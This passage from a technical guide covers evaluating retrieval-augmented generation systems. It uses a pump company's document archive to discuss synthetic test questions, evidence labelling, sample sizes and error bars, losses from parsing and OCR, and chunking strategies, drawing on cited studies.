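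This ranking was fairly easy to get right because systems that retrieved more chunks usually did better on both kinds of question. The generated questions were also easier, since the top chunk was often enough to answer them. On most of the human sets, the system did clearly worse when it retrieved only one chunk. A company that relied on generated questions might therefore set k too low.

When van Elburg and colleagues varied the generator instead, the two kinds of question often produced different rankings, some of them partly reversed. GPT-4o had written the synthetic questions and was also one of the five generators under test, so they suspect that the questions may have favoured its style. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues found a similar effect in search, where systems based on GPT models did relatively well on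 queries written by GPT-4. However, they had only 18 such queries, and *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) had found little or no favouritism of this kind. Both studies found that systems in general scored higher on generated queries.

### Borrowed wording and missing answers

The scores are high partly because a model writing a question from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words, which particularly helps keyword search. *FormBench* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) measured this effect on 1,500 generated questions about patents for products such as coatings and cosmetics. A second model reworded the questions until at most half of the original overlap in vocabulary remained. The table shows a ranking score that is 1 if the right passage always comes first and 0 if it never reaches the top ten.

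| Search method | Original questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.377 | 0.085 |
| Qwen3 embeddings, not trained on patents | 0.238 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3 embeddings, trained on this benchmark | 0.415 | 0.216 |

Keyword search was clearly better than the untrained embeddings with the original wording, but worse after rewording. Nobody had checked whether the reworded questions still meant the same thing, so lost information may explain part of the fall in all three rows. Rewording every question would also bias the test against keyword search, because technicians do type part numbers exactly as they appear in the manual. Still, the reversal may explain why the two studies of ranking differ. Van Elburg and colleagues varied only how many chunks an embedding search returned, while Kucia and Gawlik compared embedding search with a hybrid that included keywords.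 Generated questions seem reasonably safe for choosing the number of chunks, but unsafe for deciding whether to add keyword search.

Hiding the source passage from the model reduces the problem but may not remove it. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) studied 77,004 queries that eight models wrote for 100 search topics. For someone worried about the symptoms of mad cow disease, one model wrote a query containing "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease", a term the person would probably learn only from the results. In 97 of the 100 topics, some queries contained terms that were prominent in the relevant documents but that no human searcher had used. Telling the models to avoid such terms didn't eliminate them, but filtering the queries afterwards removed 99%. The terms explained less than 2% of the variation in evaluation results, so their main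 harm is making the queries less realistic.

The question generator for *LiveRAG* (2025) lets a tester set the type of user and whether the wording should be close to the document's or distant from it. It is better not to let a model pick the most realistic questions, because in *ExpertGenQA* (2025) an automatic quality rater scored reworded generated questions higher than questions written by experts.

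The other typical bias is that a question generated from a document always has an answer in that document. In the Warsaw survey, no single page could answer 49% of the students' questions, because they needed live data or personal details or were too vague. The share for pump agents may be quite different. But a company that tests only with generated questions won't find out how its system handles questions that no single page can answer, and these could be a large share of the questions it receives.

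Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch. That is enough to reveal a 30-point gap between results on real and generated questions, and it will show how agents word their questions. The pump company could use generated questions to check that every part of the archive is searchable and to narrow the range of k. It could keep the real and expert questions for choosing the search method and generator and for the final test.

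### Marking evidence by its place in the document

The simplest way to record gold evidence is to note which chunk contains it. *Dhara Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Indian knowledge texts, does this with expert annotators. The method works only while the chunks stay the same. If the pump company changes its chunk size from 800 tokens to 400, chunk 212 will contain different text and all the labels will be useless. Labelling by chunk also causes problems when chunks overlap. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) counts two overlapping chunks with the same evidence as two separate pieces, so a system that finds one of them appears to have missed half the evidence.

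It is better to record the evidence's position in the source document. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (2026) records the start and end character positions of the evidence and counts a chunk as correct if it overlaps that span. The tester can then split the document in any way and identify the correct chunks automatically. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same rule to compare chunking methods. The rule is lenient, because a chunk that ends just after "P-40" counts as correct for overlapping the warranty row, even though it leaves out the 24 months. For short facts, it makes sense to require that a chunk contain the whole span.

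Character positions must be exact. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) warns that a small shift would silently corrupt every relevance judgment. Its software records positions while it assembles the text instead of searching for them later, then checks that the sections fit together without gaps. A simple safeguard is to store the quoted words too and confirm that they still appear at the recorded position.

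Two parsers rarely produce the same text from a PDF, so changing the parser shifts the positions of the evidence. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore matches words instead, and counts a chunk if it contains the exact evidence or at least 80% of its tokens. This tolerates small differences in parsing, but it can accept the wrong fact. For example, if the evidence is "The P-40 is covered for 24 months from the date of installation", the sentence "The P-45 is covered for 12 months from the date of installation" would pass because it shares ten of the twelve words, or 83%. The company should therefore also require an exact match on model numbers, dates and quantities.

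Parsing doesn't change page numbers or boxes drawn on the page image. Loison and colleagues recorded both. Their annotators usually agreed on the relevant content but drew the boxes differently. On average, two annotators' boxes overlapped on only half of the total area they marked. A good label for the warranty row would therefore contain the file and its version, the page, the exact words, and the character positions in one reference copy of the text. Labels for whole documents, like those in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), are quicker to make and suit short help articles, but with a 200-page manual, retrieving any chunk of it would count as a success.

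Some questions have more than one relevant passage, and the label has to record whether any one of them is enough or all are needed. If the manual repeats the warranty period, either passage should count, but a comparison of two pumps needs evidence for both. Annotators will also miss some valid passages, and a system that retrieves one of these will be marked wrong. Models can help find candidate passages. On *STCALIR* (2026), a collection of Algerian legal texts, 11 search systems ranked in much the same order with partly machine-made labels as with human labels. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.82 to 0.89, depending on the retrieval measure, which means that about three to five of the 55 pairs of systems were ordered differently.

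### Separating tuning from the final test

If the company tries ten configurations on 100 questions and picks the best, the winner's score will be too high, because it was partly lucky. Suppose all ten have a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 86% on average. In practice the ten will fail on many of the same questions, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The company should therefore choose a configuration on one set of questions and measure it on another, unused set. If the company then changes the system because of the final result, it will need new questions for the next final test, because it has now used the old ones for tuning.

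The two sets must also differ enough in content, so two wordings of the same warranty question should go into the same set. Venugopal and colleagues went further and assigned whole patents to either training or testing. Splitting by document matters most when the company trains a component on its questions, as Venugopal and colleagues did with embedding models. When the company is choosing among existing configurations, a strict split by document may be impractical, since one popular document can attract a quarter of all questions. The company can reasonably split logged questions by date instead. Benchmark builders have a similar problem with public test sets, which is why Loison and colleagues keep two of their ten collections private.

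A different kind of leakage occurs when the generator already knows the answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, gave GPT-5 three public question sets without any documents, and it answered 50% to 75% of the questions correctly. When they replaced the people, places and other entities with invented ones, its accuracy fell to 1% to 14%. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) points out that the usual checks for test questions in the training data can't detect this problem, because a model may have learned the facts from other text.

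The pump company's contracts are private, but its manuals may well be online, so the model may already know some of the answers. The company can easily copy Liu and colleagues' check by running every question once without documents and once with only the gold evidence. Questions that the model answers correctly without documents are weak tests of retrieval. The company can keep them, because agents will ask them too, but it should report their results separately. A correct answer without documents can also be a guess, for example when the answer is a common warranty period such as 24 months. Liu and colleagues asked each of their new questions three times without documents and rejected any that was answered correctly even once. If the model fails even with the gold evidence, someone should check the question and its label before blaming the model.

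### How many questions are enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the uncertainty in the score is:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. At 80% accuracy with 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, and the margin is 7.8 percentage points. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

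The last column of the table is for serious failures, such as revealing a confidential contract. It gives the highest failure rate that is plausible if the test finds no such failures.

| Questions | Margin at 80% accuracy | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.1 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | ±4.5 points | 1.0% |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | 0.7% |
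| 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.3% |

To see where the last column comes from, suppose the true failure rate is 1%. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 questions is then 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Seeing none would be surprising if the rate were above 1%, but not if it were slightly lower. At 10,000 questions a month, a 1% rate means 100 serious failures. Dividing 3 by the number of test questions gives nearly the same limit on the failure rate.

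These margins apply to each part of the grid as well as to the whole. With 400 questions in total, the company can estimate overall accuracy fairly well, but the margin for the 50 unanswerable questions is at least 11 points unless accuracy on them is above 80%. If a decision depends on one type of question, the test needs a few hundred questions of that type. The margins also cover only the error that comes from sampling questions at random. A thousand generated questions would give a precise estimate of accuracy on generated questions, which may differ from accuracy on the questions users ask.

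Comparing two configurations requires fewer questions if both answer the same ones. Suppose A and B each answer 400 questions. Both are right on 296 and both are wrong on 56, A alone is right on 30, and B alone is right on 18. A scores 81.5% and B 78.5%, a lead of 3 points. Treating the two scores as separate experiments gives the lead a margin of 5.5 points. But the 352 questions on which they agree don't help to show which is better, and a paired comparison uses only the difference on each question:

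margin = 1.96 × √(((30 + 18) / 400 − 0.03²) / 400) ≈ 0.034

The lead is therefore 3 points, give or take 3.4, so B could be slightly better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would happen about one time in nine. The company might still choose A if it costs the same, but it shouldn't pay much more for it.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level:

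number of questions = 7.85 × variance of the differences / (difference to detect)²

In his example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. With the variance from the pump comparison (0.119), it takes about 1,040, while detecting a 6-point difference takes about 260. For many companies, it makes sense to stop looking for small improvements. When a company compares many pairs of configurations, some will appear to differ just by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, includes standard corrections for this. Running the same questions repeatedly reduces the effect of randomness in a model's answers but can't replace new questions.

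### Several questions about one document

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Five questions about the same scanned manual are not, because if the parser garbles the scan, the system may fail on all five. Miller compared the usual standard error with one that accounts for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the corrected error was three times as large (1.34 points instead of 0.44). On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

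Miller's correction adds up the products of the errors for every pair of questions in the same group. For groups of equal size, a simpler rule gives a good idea of the effect:

effective number of questions = actual number / (1 + (questions per document − 1) × correlation)

If the pump company writes five questions about each of 80 documents, and the correlation between results for the same document is 0.5, its 400 questions provide only as much information as 400 / 3, or about 133, independent questions. The margin of error at 80% accuracy is then 6.8 points instead of 3.9. The company can estimate the actual correlation from a pilot, or use software such as *evalci*, which repeatedly draws random samples of whole groups and measures how much the score varies. Questions can also be grouped by the person who wrote them. The 322 student questions in Warsaw came from 89 students, and Kucia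 and Gawlik acknowledge that their tests treated the questions as independent.

With the same correlation, writing five more questions about each of the 80 documents would raise the effective number of questions only from 133 to 145. Writing those 400 questions about 80 other documents instead would raise it to 267.

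## Testing how documents are converted to text

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a contract in which a delivery deadline of 90 days was crossed out and replaced with 60, and a late penalty of $5,000 per day was crossed out and replaced with $2,000. The OCR software got every character right but dropped the strikethrough lines, so its output read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". A language model given this text did not identify which terms applied, and its answer attributed the confusion to drafting errors, so a reader will look for the fault in the contract rather than in the OCR software.

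The pump company can find this kind of damage by running its test questions twice, once on the parser's text and once on text that a person has corrected. Correcting text is slow, so it helps to know first what parsers tend to lose and which losses affect answers.

### What parsing can lose

*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 240 types of parsing error. The errors below come from that list, and the examples come from the pump archive.

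| What the parser loses | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading order | It reads straight across two columns. | A sentence starts with how to prime the pump and ends with how to store it. |
| Table structure | It skips an empty cell, and the later values move left. | The P-40's cover for the motor appears under "Seals". |
| Headings | It turns a heading into ordinary text. | Repair steps no longer stand under the heading "P-45". |
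| Footnotes | It attaches the footnote mark to a number. | "24 months" with footnote 1 becomes "241 months". |
| Formulas | It loses an exponent. | A pressure limit of 10⁶ pascals becomes 106. |
| Formatting | It drops a strikethrough. | A cancelled call-out fee looks current. |

Doulcet and colleagues grade an error as critical if it can mislead a reader, and as major if it leaves a visible gap. By this standard, a warranty period in the wrong column is worse than a missing one. This grading is a matter of judgment, but it suits RAG systems well because a generator given no warranty period may at least abstain from answering.

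Reading order matters beyond two-column pages. *StruNRAG* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bilingual benchmark for damage such as stray lines inside a paragraph and paragraphs that run into each other. Such damage can garble sentences even when every word is correct.

Lost formatting is easy to overlook because the text looks complete. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, tested its effect on 76 real policy documents in Word format. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to list every requirement that the author had marked for attention, and took the correct answers from the formatting codes in the files. They measured F1, which combines the share of marked requirements that the model found with the share of its listed requirements that were marked. F1 was 0.69 with their own parser, which keeps formatting. It was 0.15 with docling, a widely used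 open-source parser, and 0.08 with plain text. Docling's text also led the model to list about four times as many unmarked requirements, so the model was guessing rather than abstaining.

Removing highlighting or colour from the text lowered the score by 0.26 to 0.30, while removing strikethrough made no difference. The strikethrough result doesn't contradict the contract example, because the Amazon researchers had defined a marked requirement as one in red or highlighted text, so other formatting had little chance to affect the score. Their data on how often documents use such marking may be more useful to the pump company. Of about 6,460 Word policy documents, a third contained red or highlighted text, and a tenth used it on a sentence that expressed an obligation. The researchers' parser at first missed headers, footers, footnotes and tracked changes, which they discovered only when they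 tried it on somebody else's benchmark.

### Why parsing accuracy is a poor guide to answer accuracy

The contract comes from work on InduOCRBench, a benchmark of 570 documents with 3,402 pages. Sun and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from company workflows, found that most had simple layouts, and selected 11 difficult types and some normal documents for comparison. They ran ten parsers on the selected documents and passed each parser's text to the same RAG pipeline. The pipeline searched chunks of up to 256 tokens, reranked the top 100, and gave the best ten to GPT-5.

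All ten parsers scored lower on the new documents than on OmniDocBench, a standard benchmark. PaddleOCR-VL, which did best on the new documents, fell from 92.9 to 78.2. These scores average the accuracy of text, formulas and tables, and table accuracy usually fell most. HunyuanOCR still scored 86.1 for text, but its table score fell from 91.8 to 52.5.

The next table compares average parsing accuracy with the share of questions that the system answered correctly.

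| Type of document | Parsing accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Meaningful formatting | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4% | 88.7% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very wide pages | 28.1% | 49.1% |

Documents with meaningful formatting and documents with watermarks had similar parsing accuracy, but their answer accuracy differed by 37 points. Parsing accuracy is measured over the whole page, whereas an answer usually depends on a few words. Suppose the page with the P-40's warranty has 2,000 characters. If the parser's only mistake is reading 24 months as 21, the answer will be wrong even though 99.95% of the characters are right. If a watermark garbles 300 characters of the introduction, parsing accuracy is 85%, but the answer is unaffected.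 A language model can also often guess a garbled word from the words around it, but if the parser drops a strikethrough, the model can't tell that the term was crossed out.

When answer accuracy is higher than parsing accuracy, Sun and colleagues say the model is compensating for parsing errors. That may be partly right, but the two percentages measure different things, so an answer score of 90% next to a parsing score of 80% doesn't prove that the model repaired anything. It is better to compare answers from parsed text with answers from perfect text. On very wide pages, using PaddleOCR-VL's text instead of perfect text reduced both the recall of evidence and answer accuracy by about 22 points, so most of the damage probably occurred in the search. On documents with meaningful formatting, recall fell by 11 points and answer accuracy by 41. The retriever still found much of the right text,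 but the generator received it without the formatting that the questions were about.

The questions help explain the size of that second drop. GPT-5 wrote the questions for most document types, but people wrote those for the formatted documents, specifically to refer to underlined, bold or red text. A parser that ignores colour must fail on a question about the red text, however well it reads the words. The 52.8% therefore shows how poorly systems perform when users ask about formatting, but not how often users do so. The benchmark also contains so many difficult documents that its averages don't describe an ordinary archive. Another limitation is that a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the answers.

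Sun and colleagues say that perfect text gave 100% answer accuracy for all 11 difficult types, but in a later comparison, GPT-5 scored 89.76% with perfect text and 73.54% with parsed text. They may have first kept only questions that the system could answer from perfect text and later dropped that condition, but they don't explain the discrepancy in the paper or its appendix. Parsing lowers accuracy by 26 points if the starting point is 100% and by 16 if it is 89.76%. The average loss they report is 16.22 points, which matches the 89.76% starting point. The pump company should measure its own system's accuracy with perfect text rather than assume it is 100%.

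### The earlier comparison with corrected text

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had already compared parsed with corrected text on a larger scale in *OCR Hinders RAG* (December 2024). Their benchmark, OHRBench, has 1,261 PDFs from seven fields, including law, finance and manuals. Experts corrected the output of a commercial parser, and GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's 8,498 questions from the corrected text. The table shows F1, which here measures word overlap between the system's answer and the reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100.

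| Where the answer was | Corrected text | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MinerU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 45.0 | 40.6 | 41.4 |
| Table | 34.6 | 31.1 | 28.5 |
| Formula | 28.0 | 26.1 | 23.0 |
| Chart | 32.9 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| Paragraphs to be joined in the right order | 18.7 | 8.8 | 17.8 |
| All questions | 36.1 | 31.1 | 30.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that reads images, was the best parser overall but still lost 14% of the score. MinerU, a pipeline of specialized components, was much worse with charts but twice as good at keeping paragraphs in order. The better choice for the pump company depends on whether agents ask more about pump curves or about long two-column instructions.

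The scores are low even with corrected text, partly because the system gave small models only two chunks to read. They are a poor guide to how well a system would do today. The parser comparison is also from 2024 and 2025, but the basic method is the one to copy. It changes only the text and keeps the questions and the rest of the system fixed.

Zhang and colleagues also found that edit distance, a common measure of parsing quality, could rank parsers wrongly. It counts the characters one must insert, delete or replace to get the correct text, here as a share of that text's length. The parser Marker had a worse edit distance than MinerU (0.28 against 0.24), but the retriever found more of the evidence in Marker's output (56.6 against 50.1). The final answers were about equally good with both parsers.

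### How good parsers are now

Parsers have improved since then, but even the best still make mistakes that matter. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models, including releases up to September 2026, on 1,475 computer-generated pages. Each page came in three versions: a clean image, an image with simulated damage, and either a photograph or a screenshot compressed as social media would compress it. The best average score was 79.7 out of 100. On average, models scored 3.3 points lower on pages with simulated damage than on clean ones, and 11.6 points lower on photographs and screenshots.

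Image quality also changed the ranking. TeleOCR was the best parser on clean pages, at 87.2, but scored 69.1 on the photographed and reshared ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash came sixth on clean pages, at 80.0, and first on the others, at 75.7. A company with many old scans could choose the wrong parser if it tested parsers only on its newest PDFs. Simulated damage would be a weak substitute for real scans.

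Doulcet and colleagues tested 44 parsers and settings on 4,317 pages. The highest score was 90.1, and the best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5.5, got 85.7. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells the top-scoring parser, and they did not test whether their scores predict errors in applications such as RAG. Their scoring method is still useful. A page's score measures how much of its content the parser recovered, up to a limit that falls with every serious error. On one page, Mistral's parser invented a table of percentages. An older measure gave 98.6 both to this output and to one without the invented table, while the new method gave them 58.7 and 100, respectively.

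Scores for charts ranged from 1.2 to 92.6, because several parsers by default describe a chart in words and leave out its data. Changing a setting may fix a problem like this. Price is a weaker guide to accuracy. LlamaIndex's cheapest option scored 84.6 at $0.004 per page, and its best scored 90.1 at $0.028. For an archive of 50,000 pages, that is $200 or $1,400. The extra $1,200 is little for a company to pay if it improves accuracy on documents that people ask about.

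### Searching images of the pages

A system can also avoid parsing by searching images of the pages. A model that handles both pictures and text divides each page image into small patches and computes an embedding for each patch. The retriever then ranks pages by how well their patches match the question. Colour, strikethrough and table layout remain visible, so this approach seems well suited to the contract.

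*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval using OCR text with retrieval using page images on 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, with about 42,000 questions. The right document was in the top five for 64% of the questions with text from a large OCR model, Llama 3.2, and for 36% with page images. The gap was about as large for badly degraded scans (59% against 31%) as for digital originals (64% against 41%), although the researchers had expected page images to be more robust for poor scans.

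Three details limit how far this result generalizes. The OCR model had 90 billion parameters and the image model only 7 billion. With a weaker OCR program, Nougat, the text approach got just 38%, so most of its advantage came from the quality of the OCR. And a text-only model wrote the questions, so it must have worked from extracted text, which probably favoured the text approach. The image model was clearly better on ViDoRe, the benchmark its developers had trained it on, with 67% against 41%. (The paper reports identical scores for both OCR programs on ViDoRe, to four decimal places, so one set may be a mistake.) Newer image models may do better on unfamiliar documents, but a good score on a public benchmark isn't enough reason to expect it.

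The generator can read page images even when the retriever searches text. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of the parsed text, average accuracy fell from 74% to 53%, but accuracy on documents whose formatting carries meaning rose from 40% to 52%. The pump company might therefore send images of contracts with crossed-out or coloured terms and text for everything else. It can compare the two versions using the questions it already has.

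### Sorting the archive and checking it automatically

The company should first sort its documents by layout, because an average over the whole archive would hide a parser's failure on one type. Appearance matters more than subject here, so a manual scanned in 2009 belongs with the scanned warranty policies, not with a recent manual exported from Word. A random sample of 200 files should be enough to find the main types and estimate how common they are. Rare types that matter, such as contracts with tracked changes, need a separate search.

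Some checks need no correct text and can run on every file.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Count the characters on each page | Empty pages, skipped scans, output that stops early | Wrong text of normal length |
| Count the cells in each table row | Skipped, merged or split cells | Swapped columns or headers |
| Compare the numbers with a second parser's | Lost, altered or invented numbers | Correct numbers in the wrong place |
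| Count the headings in each document | Headings turned into ordinary text | Headings at the wrong level |
| Look for repeated paragraphs | A parser stuck in a loop | Missing paragraphs |
| Compare formatting codes in Word files with the output | Lost strikethrough, colour and tracked changes | The same losses in scans |

These checks flag only possible errors. A page with fewer than 50 characters may be a failed scan or a blank page, and a table row may have fewer cells than its neighbours because the original merges two of them. Comparing the numbers each parser extracts is probably the most valuable check for the pump archive, where so many answers are periods, pressures or prices. If one parser finds "24" on the warranty page and the other doesn't, someone should look at the page. But if both parsers mistakenly read a table column by column, their numbers will still match and the check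 will miss the error, so a person still needs to compare some tables with the originals.

Asking a language model to do that comparison is risky. Doulcet and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a page with two versions of its text and asked which was better. It usually preferred a correct version to a faulty one, but when both had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time.

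### Comparing parsed with corrected text

For the main test, the company picks documents at random from each type and corrects their text by hand against the original pages. It should correct short documents in full and whole sections of long manuals. Correcting only the passages that contain answers would give them an unrealistic advantage over neighbouring passages in the search.

Three decisions affect whether the comparison is fair. First, the corrected text needs to show formatting that carries meaning, for example by labelling crossed-out terms as deleted. Otherwise both versions will lack the same information, and the test won't show the loss. Second, tables should have the same format in both versions. Zhang and colleagues found that retrieval was worse with tables in HTML (the markup language of web pages) than in Markdown, a simpler notation. But when the models received the right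 page, their answers were worse with Markdown, because it can't represent merged cells. If the corrector changes the format while fixing errors, the test can't separate the effects of the two changes. Third, a second person should check the corrections. In InduOCRBench, only a third of the documents passed inspection the first time.

The company then builds two indexes that differ only in the text of these documents. Both should include the rest of the archive so the search is realistic. The boundaries between chunks will shift a little, as they would with any new parser. The company runs every question on both indexes with the same retriever, prompt and generator.

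Suppose 100 questions concern the scanned policies. The system answers 62 correctly with either text, 21 only with the corrected text, 3 only with the parsed text, and 14 with neither. Accuracy is then 83% with corrected text and 65% with parsed text. The formula for paired comparisons gives the margin of error for this loss of 18 points:

margin = 1.96 × √(((21 + 3) / 100 − 0.18²) / 100) ≈ 0.089

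The loss is probably between 9 and 27 points, though the range is wider if many questions concern the same few documents. The next table, also with invented figures, multiplies each type's loss by its share of expected questions.

| Type of document | Share of questions | Parsed text | Corrected text | Loss | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital manuals | 50% | 84% | 86% | 2 points | 1.0 points |
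| Scanned policies | 20% | 65% | 83% | 18 points | 3.6 points |
| Contracts | 15% | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 1.5 points |
| Meeting minutes | 15% | 84% | 86% | 2 points | 0.3 points |

Perfect parsing would raise overall accuracy by about 6.4 points. More than half of that gain would come from the scanned policies, so the company could try a more expensive parser on those alone. Where the measured loss is 2 points, the true loss may well be zero. If five of 100 questions on the manuals were answered correctly only with the corrected text, and three only with the parsed text, the margin of error would be 5.5 points. The company may want to improve the parsing of contracts despite its small effect on the average, because quoting a cancelled penalty to a customer could be expensive.

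The system gets 17% of questions about scanned policies wrong even with corrected text, so a better parser can't fix those failures. Some of them may come from how the system splits the text into chunks.

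## Testing how text is split into passages

Even perfectly parsed text can lead to a wrong answer if the system splits it in the wrong place. Suppose the P-40 section of a warranty policy runs from token 421 to token 640, starting with the heading "P-40". Tokens 431 to 445 contain the rule: "The P-40 is covered for 24 months from the date of installation." Four sentences about proof of installation follow. The next paragraph starts with the exception, at tokens 521 to 540: "For pumps that run on seawater or other salt water, this period is six months instead." If the rule and the exception are in different chunks and the retriever finds only the rule, an agent may promise 24 months of coverage to a customer who pumps seawater.

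### How each method treats the rule and its exception

Fixed-length splitting makes every chunk L tokens long and starts each new one O tokens before the end of the last. Amiri and Bocklitz (2025), in *Chunk Twice, Embed Once*, give the starting point of chunk i as token 1 + (i − 1) × (L − O). A document of N tokens therefore yields this many chunks, rounded up to a whole number:

number of chunks = ⌈(N − O) / (L − O)⌉

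Splitting 10,000 tokens into chunks of 500 with an overlap of 50 produces 23 chunks (9,950 / 450 = 22.1, rounded up). In the warranty policy, the first chunk covers tokens 1 to 500 and the second covers 451 to 950. The overlap doesn't help here because the rule is only in the first chunk and the exception is only in the second.

An overlap of O tokens protects any passage of up to O + 1 tokens. A longer passage of S tokens that fits in a chunk and starts at a random point gets cut with this probability:

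chance of a cut = (S − O − 1) / (L − O)

The rule and exception together span 110 tokens, so the chance of splitting them is 59 / 450, or 13%. Without overlap, it would be 22%. An overlap of 109 tokens would always keep them together, but the 10,000-token document would then need 26 chunks instead of 23.

Sentence splitting puts a set number of whole sentences in each chunk. With three sentences per chunk, the rule and exception can't share a chunk, because four sentences lie between them. Paragraph splitting puts a set number of whole paragraphs in each chunk. If each chunk holds two paragraphs and shares one with the next chunk, any two neighbouring paragraphs share a chunk, so the exception stays with the rule. These chunks can vary greatly in length, since some authors write much longer paragraphs than others.

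Recursive splitting tries a list of separators in order, usually paragraph breaks, line breaks, sentence ends and spaces. It uses the next separator only on pieces that are still too long, and typically joins short neighbouring pieces until a chunk is full. With a limit of 500 tokens, the first chunk has room for the section's heading and the 420 tokens before it, but not for the rule's paragraph. The second chunk therefore starts with the rule and includes the exception, but not the heading. The rule and exception are together partly by luck, because if the section had started 100 tokens earlier, the first chunk would have included the rule's paragraph but not the exception's.

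Splitting by heading starts a new chunk at each heading and splits a section further only if it is too long. The P-40's section has 220 tokens, so it becomes one chunk. Layout-aware software also tries to keep tables whole. The method fails if the policy lists its exceptions in a separate section called "Exclusions", or if the parser has turned the headings into ordinary text.

Semantic splitting aims for one topic per chunk. It computes an embedding for each sentence and cuts where the similarity between neighbouring sentences is unusually low. But a move from proof of installation to seawater may look like a change of topic, and the cut would then fall just before the exception. Some systems, of which LumberChunker is the best known, ask a language model to find the changes of topic instead.

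With parent and child chunks, the system divides large chunks into small ones, searches the small ones, and gives the generator the large chunk that contains each match. This works well here if the parent is the whole P-40 section, but if the parents are fixed 500-token blocks, the exception is still in the next block.

Late chunking reverses the usual order of splitting and embedding. The embedding model first processes the whole document, or as much as fits in its input, and produces an embedding for each token that reflects the surrounding text. The system then sets the chunk boundaries and averages the token embeddings inside each chunk. A chunk with only the exception can match a question about the P-40, even though it doesn't name the pump. But the generator still receives only the chunk's text, which doesn't identify the pump that "this period" refers to.

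### Paragraph groups against very short chunks

Fixed-length splitting looks very poor in the largest comparison. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) tested 36 splitting methods on texts from six fields with five embedding models, and measured only retrieval. An LLM judge compared each of the top five chunks with the reference answer and graded whether the chunk supported it fully, partially or not at all. The table gives the mean nDCG@5, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the search ranks the most useful chunks first.

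| Method | Setting | Mean nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph groups | Two paragraphs, one shared | 0.459 |
| Variable length | 50 to 200 tokens | 0.441 |
| Boundaries set by a language model | No fixed length | 0.415 |
| Fixed number of characters | 100 characters, 10 shared | 0.244 |

The settings explain much of the gap. A 100-character chunk has room for the P-40 rule and about half of another sentence. The questions needed information from several places, and a chunk got full marks only if it completely supported the reference answer, so chunks this short could rarely get them. The basic fixed-token method used chunks of just 50 tokens. Paragraph groups therefore differed from both methods in length and in where they were cut, and the study's results can't be used to separate the two effects. They are good evidence against tiny chunks but weak evidence against fixed-length splitting at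 normal sizes.

The best method also varied by field. Variable-length chunks did best in biology, health and physics, and paragraph groups did best in law and mathematics. No method clearly did best in agriculture. The experiment had no generator, so it could not show whether parent chunks improve answers. Shaukat and colleagues also use "late chunking" to mean splitting a document in response to the question, which differs from the usual method of that name.

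### Simple splitting at ordinary sizes

Fixed-length splitting does much better with longer chunks. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compared fixed-length splitting with more elaborate methods on 11 collections, using a chunk size of 512 and an overlap of 50. On average, the top five results included a relevant chunk for 87.7% of questions with fixed-length splitting and 89.4% with a recursive semantic method. An LLM judge scored the final answers 3.76 out of 5 with fixed-length splitting and 3.86 with the semantic method. Fixed-length splitting took under a second per collection and the semantic method took about five minutes, so processing time alone would not rule out the semantic method for an archive that rarely changes.

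LumberChunker's average answer score was much higher, at 4.35, almost entirely because it was averaged over different collections. LumberChunker finished within the 48-hour limit on only three of the collections used to score answers, and fixed-length splitting averaged 4.33 on those three. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which Renyi Qu and colleagues concluded that semantic splitting did not improve results consistently enough to justify the computation it required.

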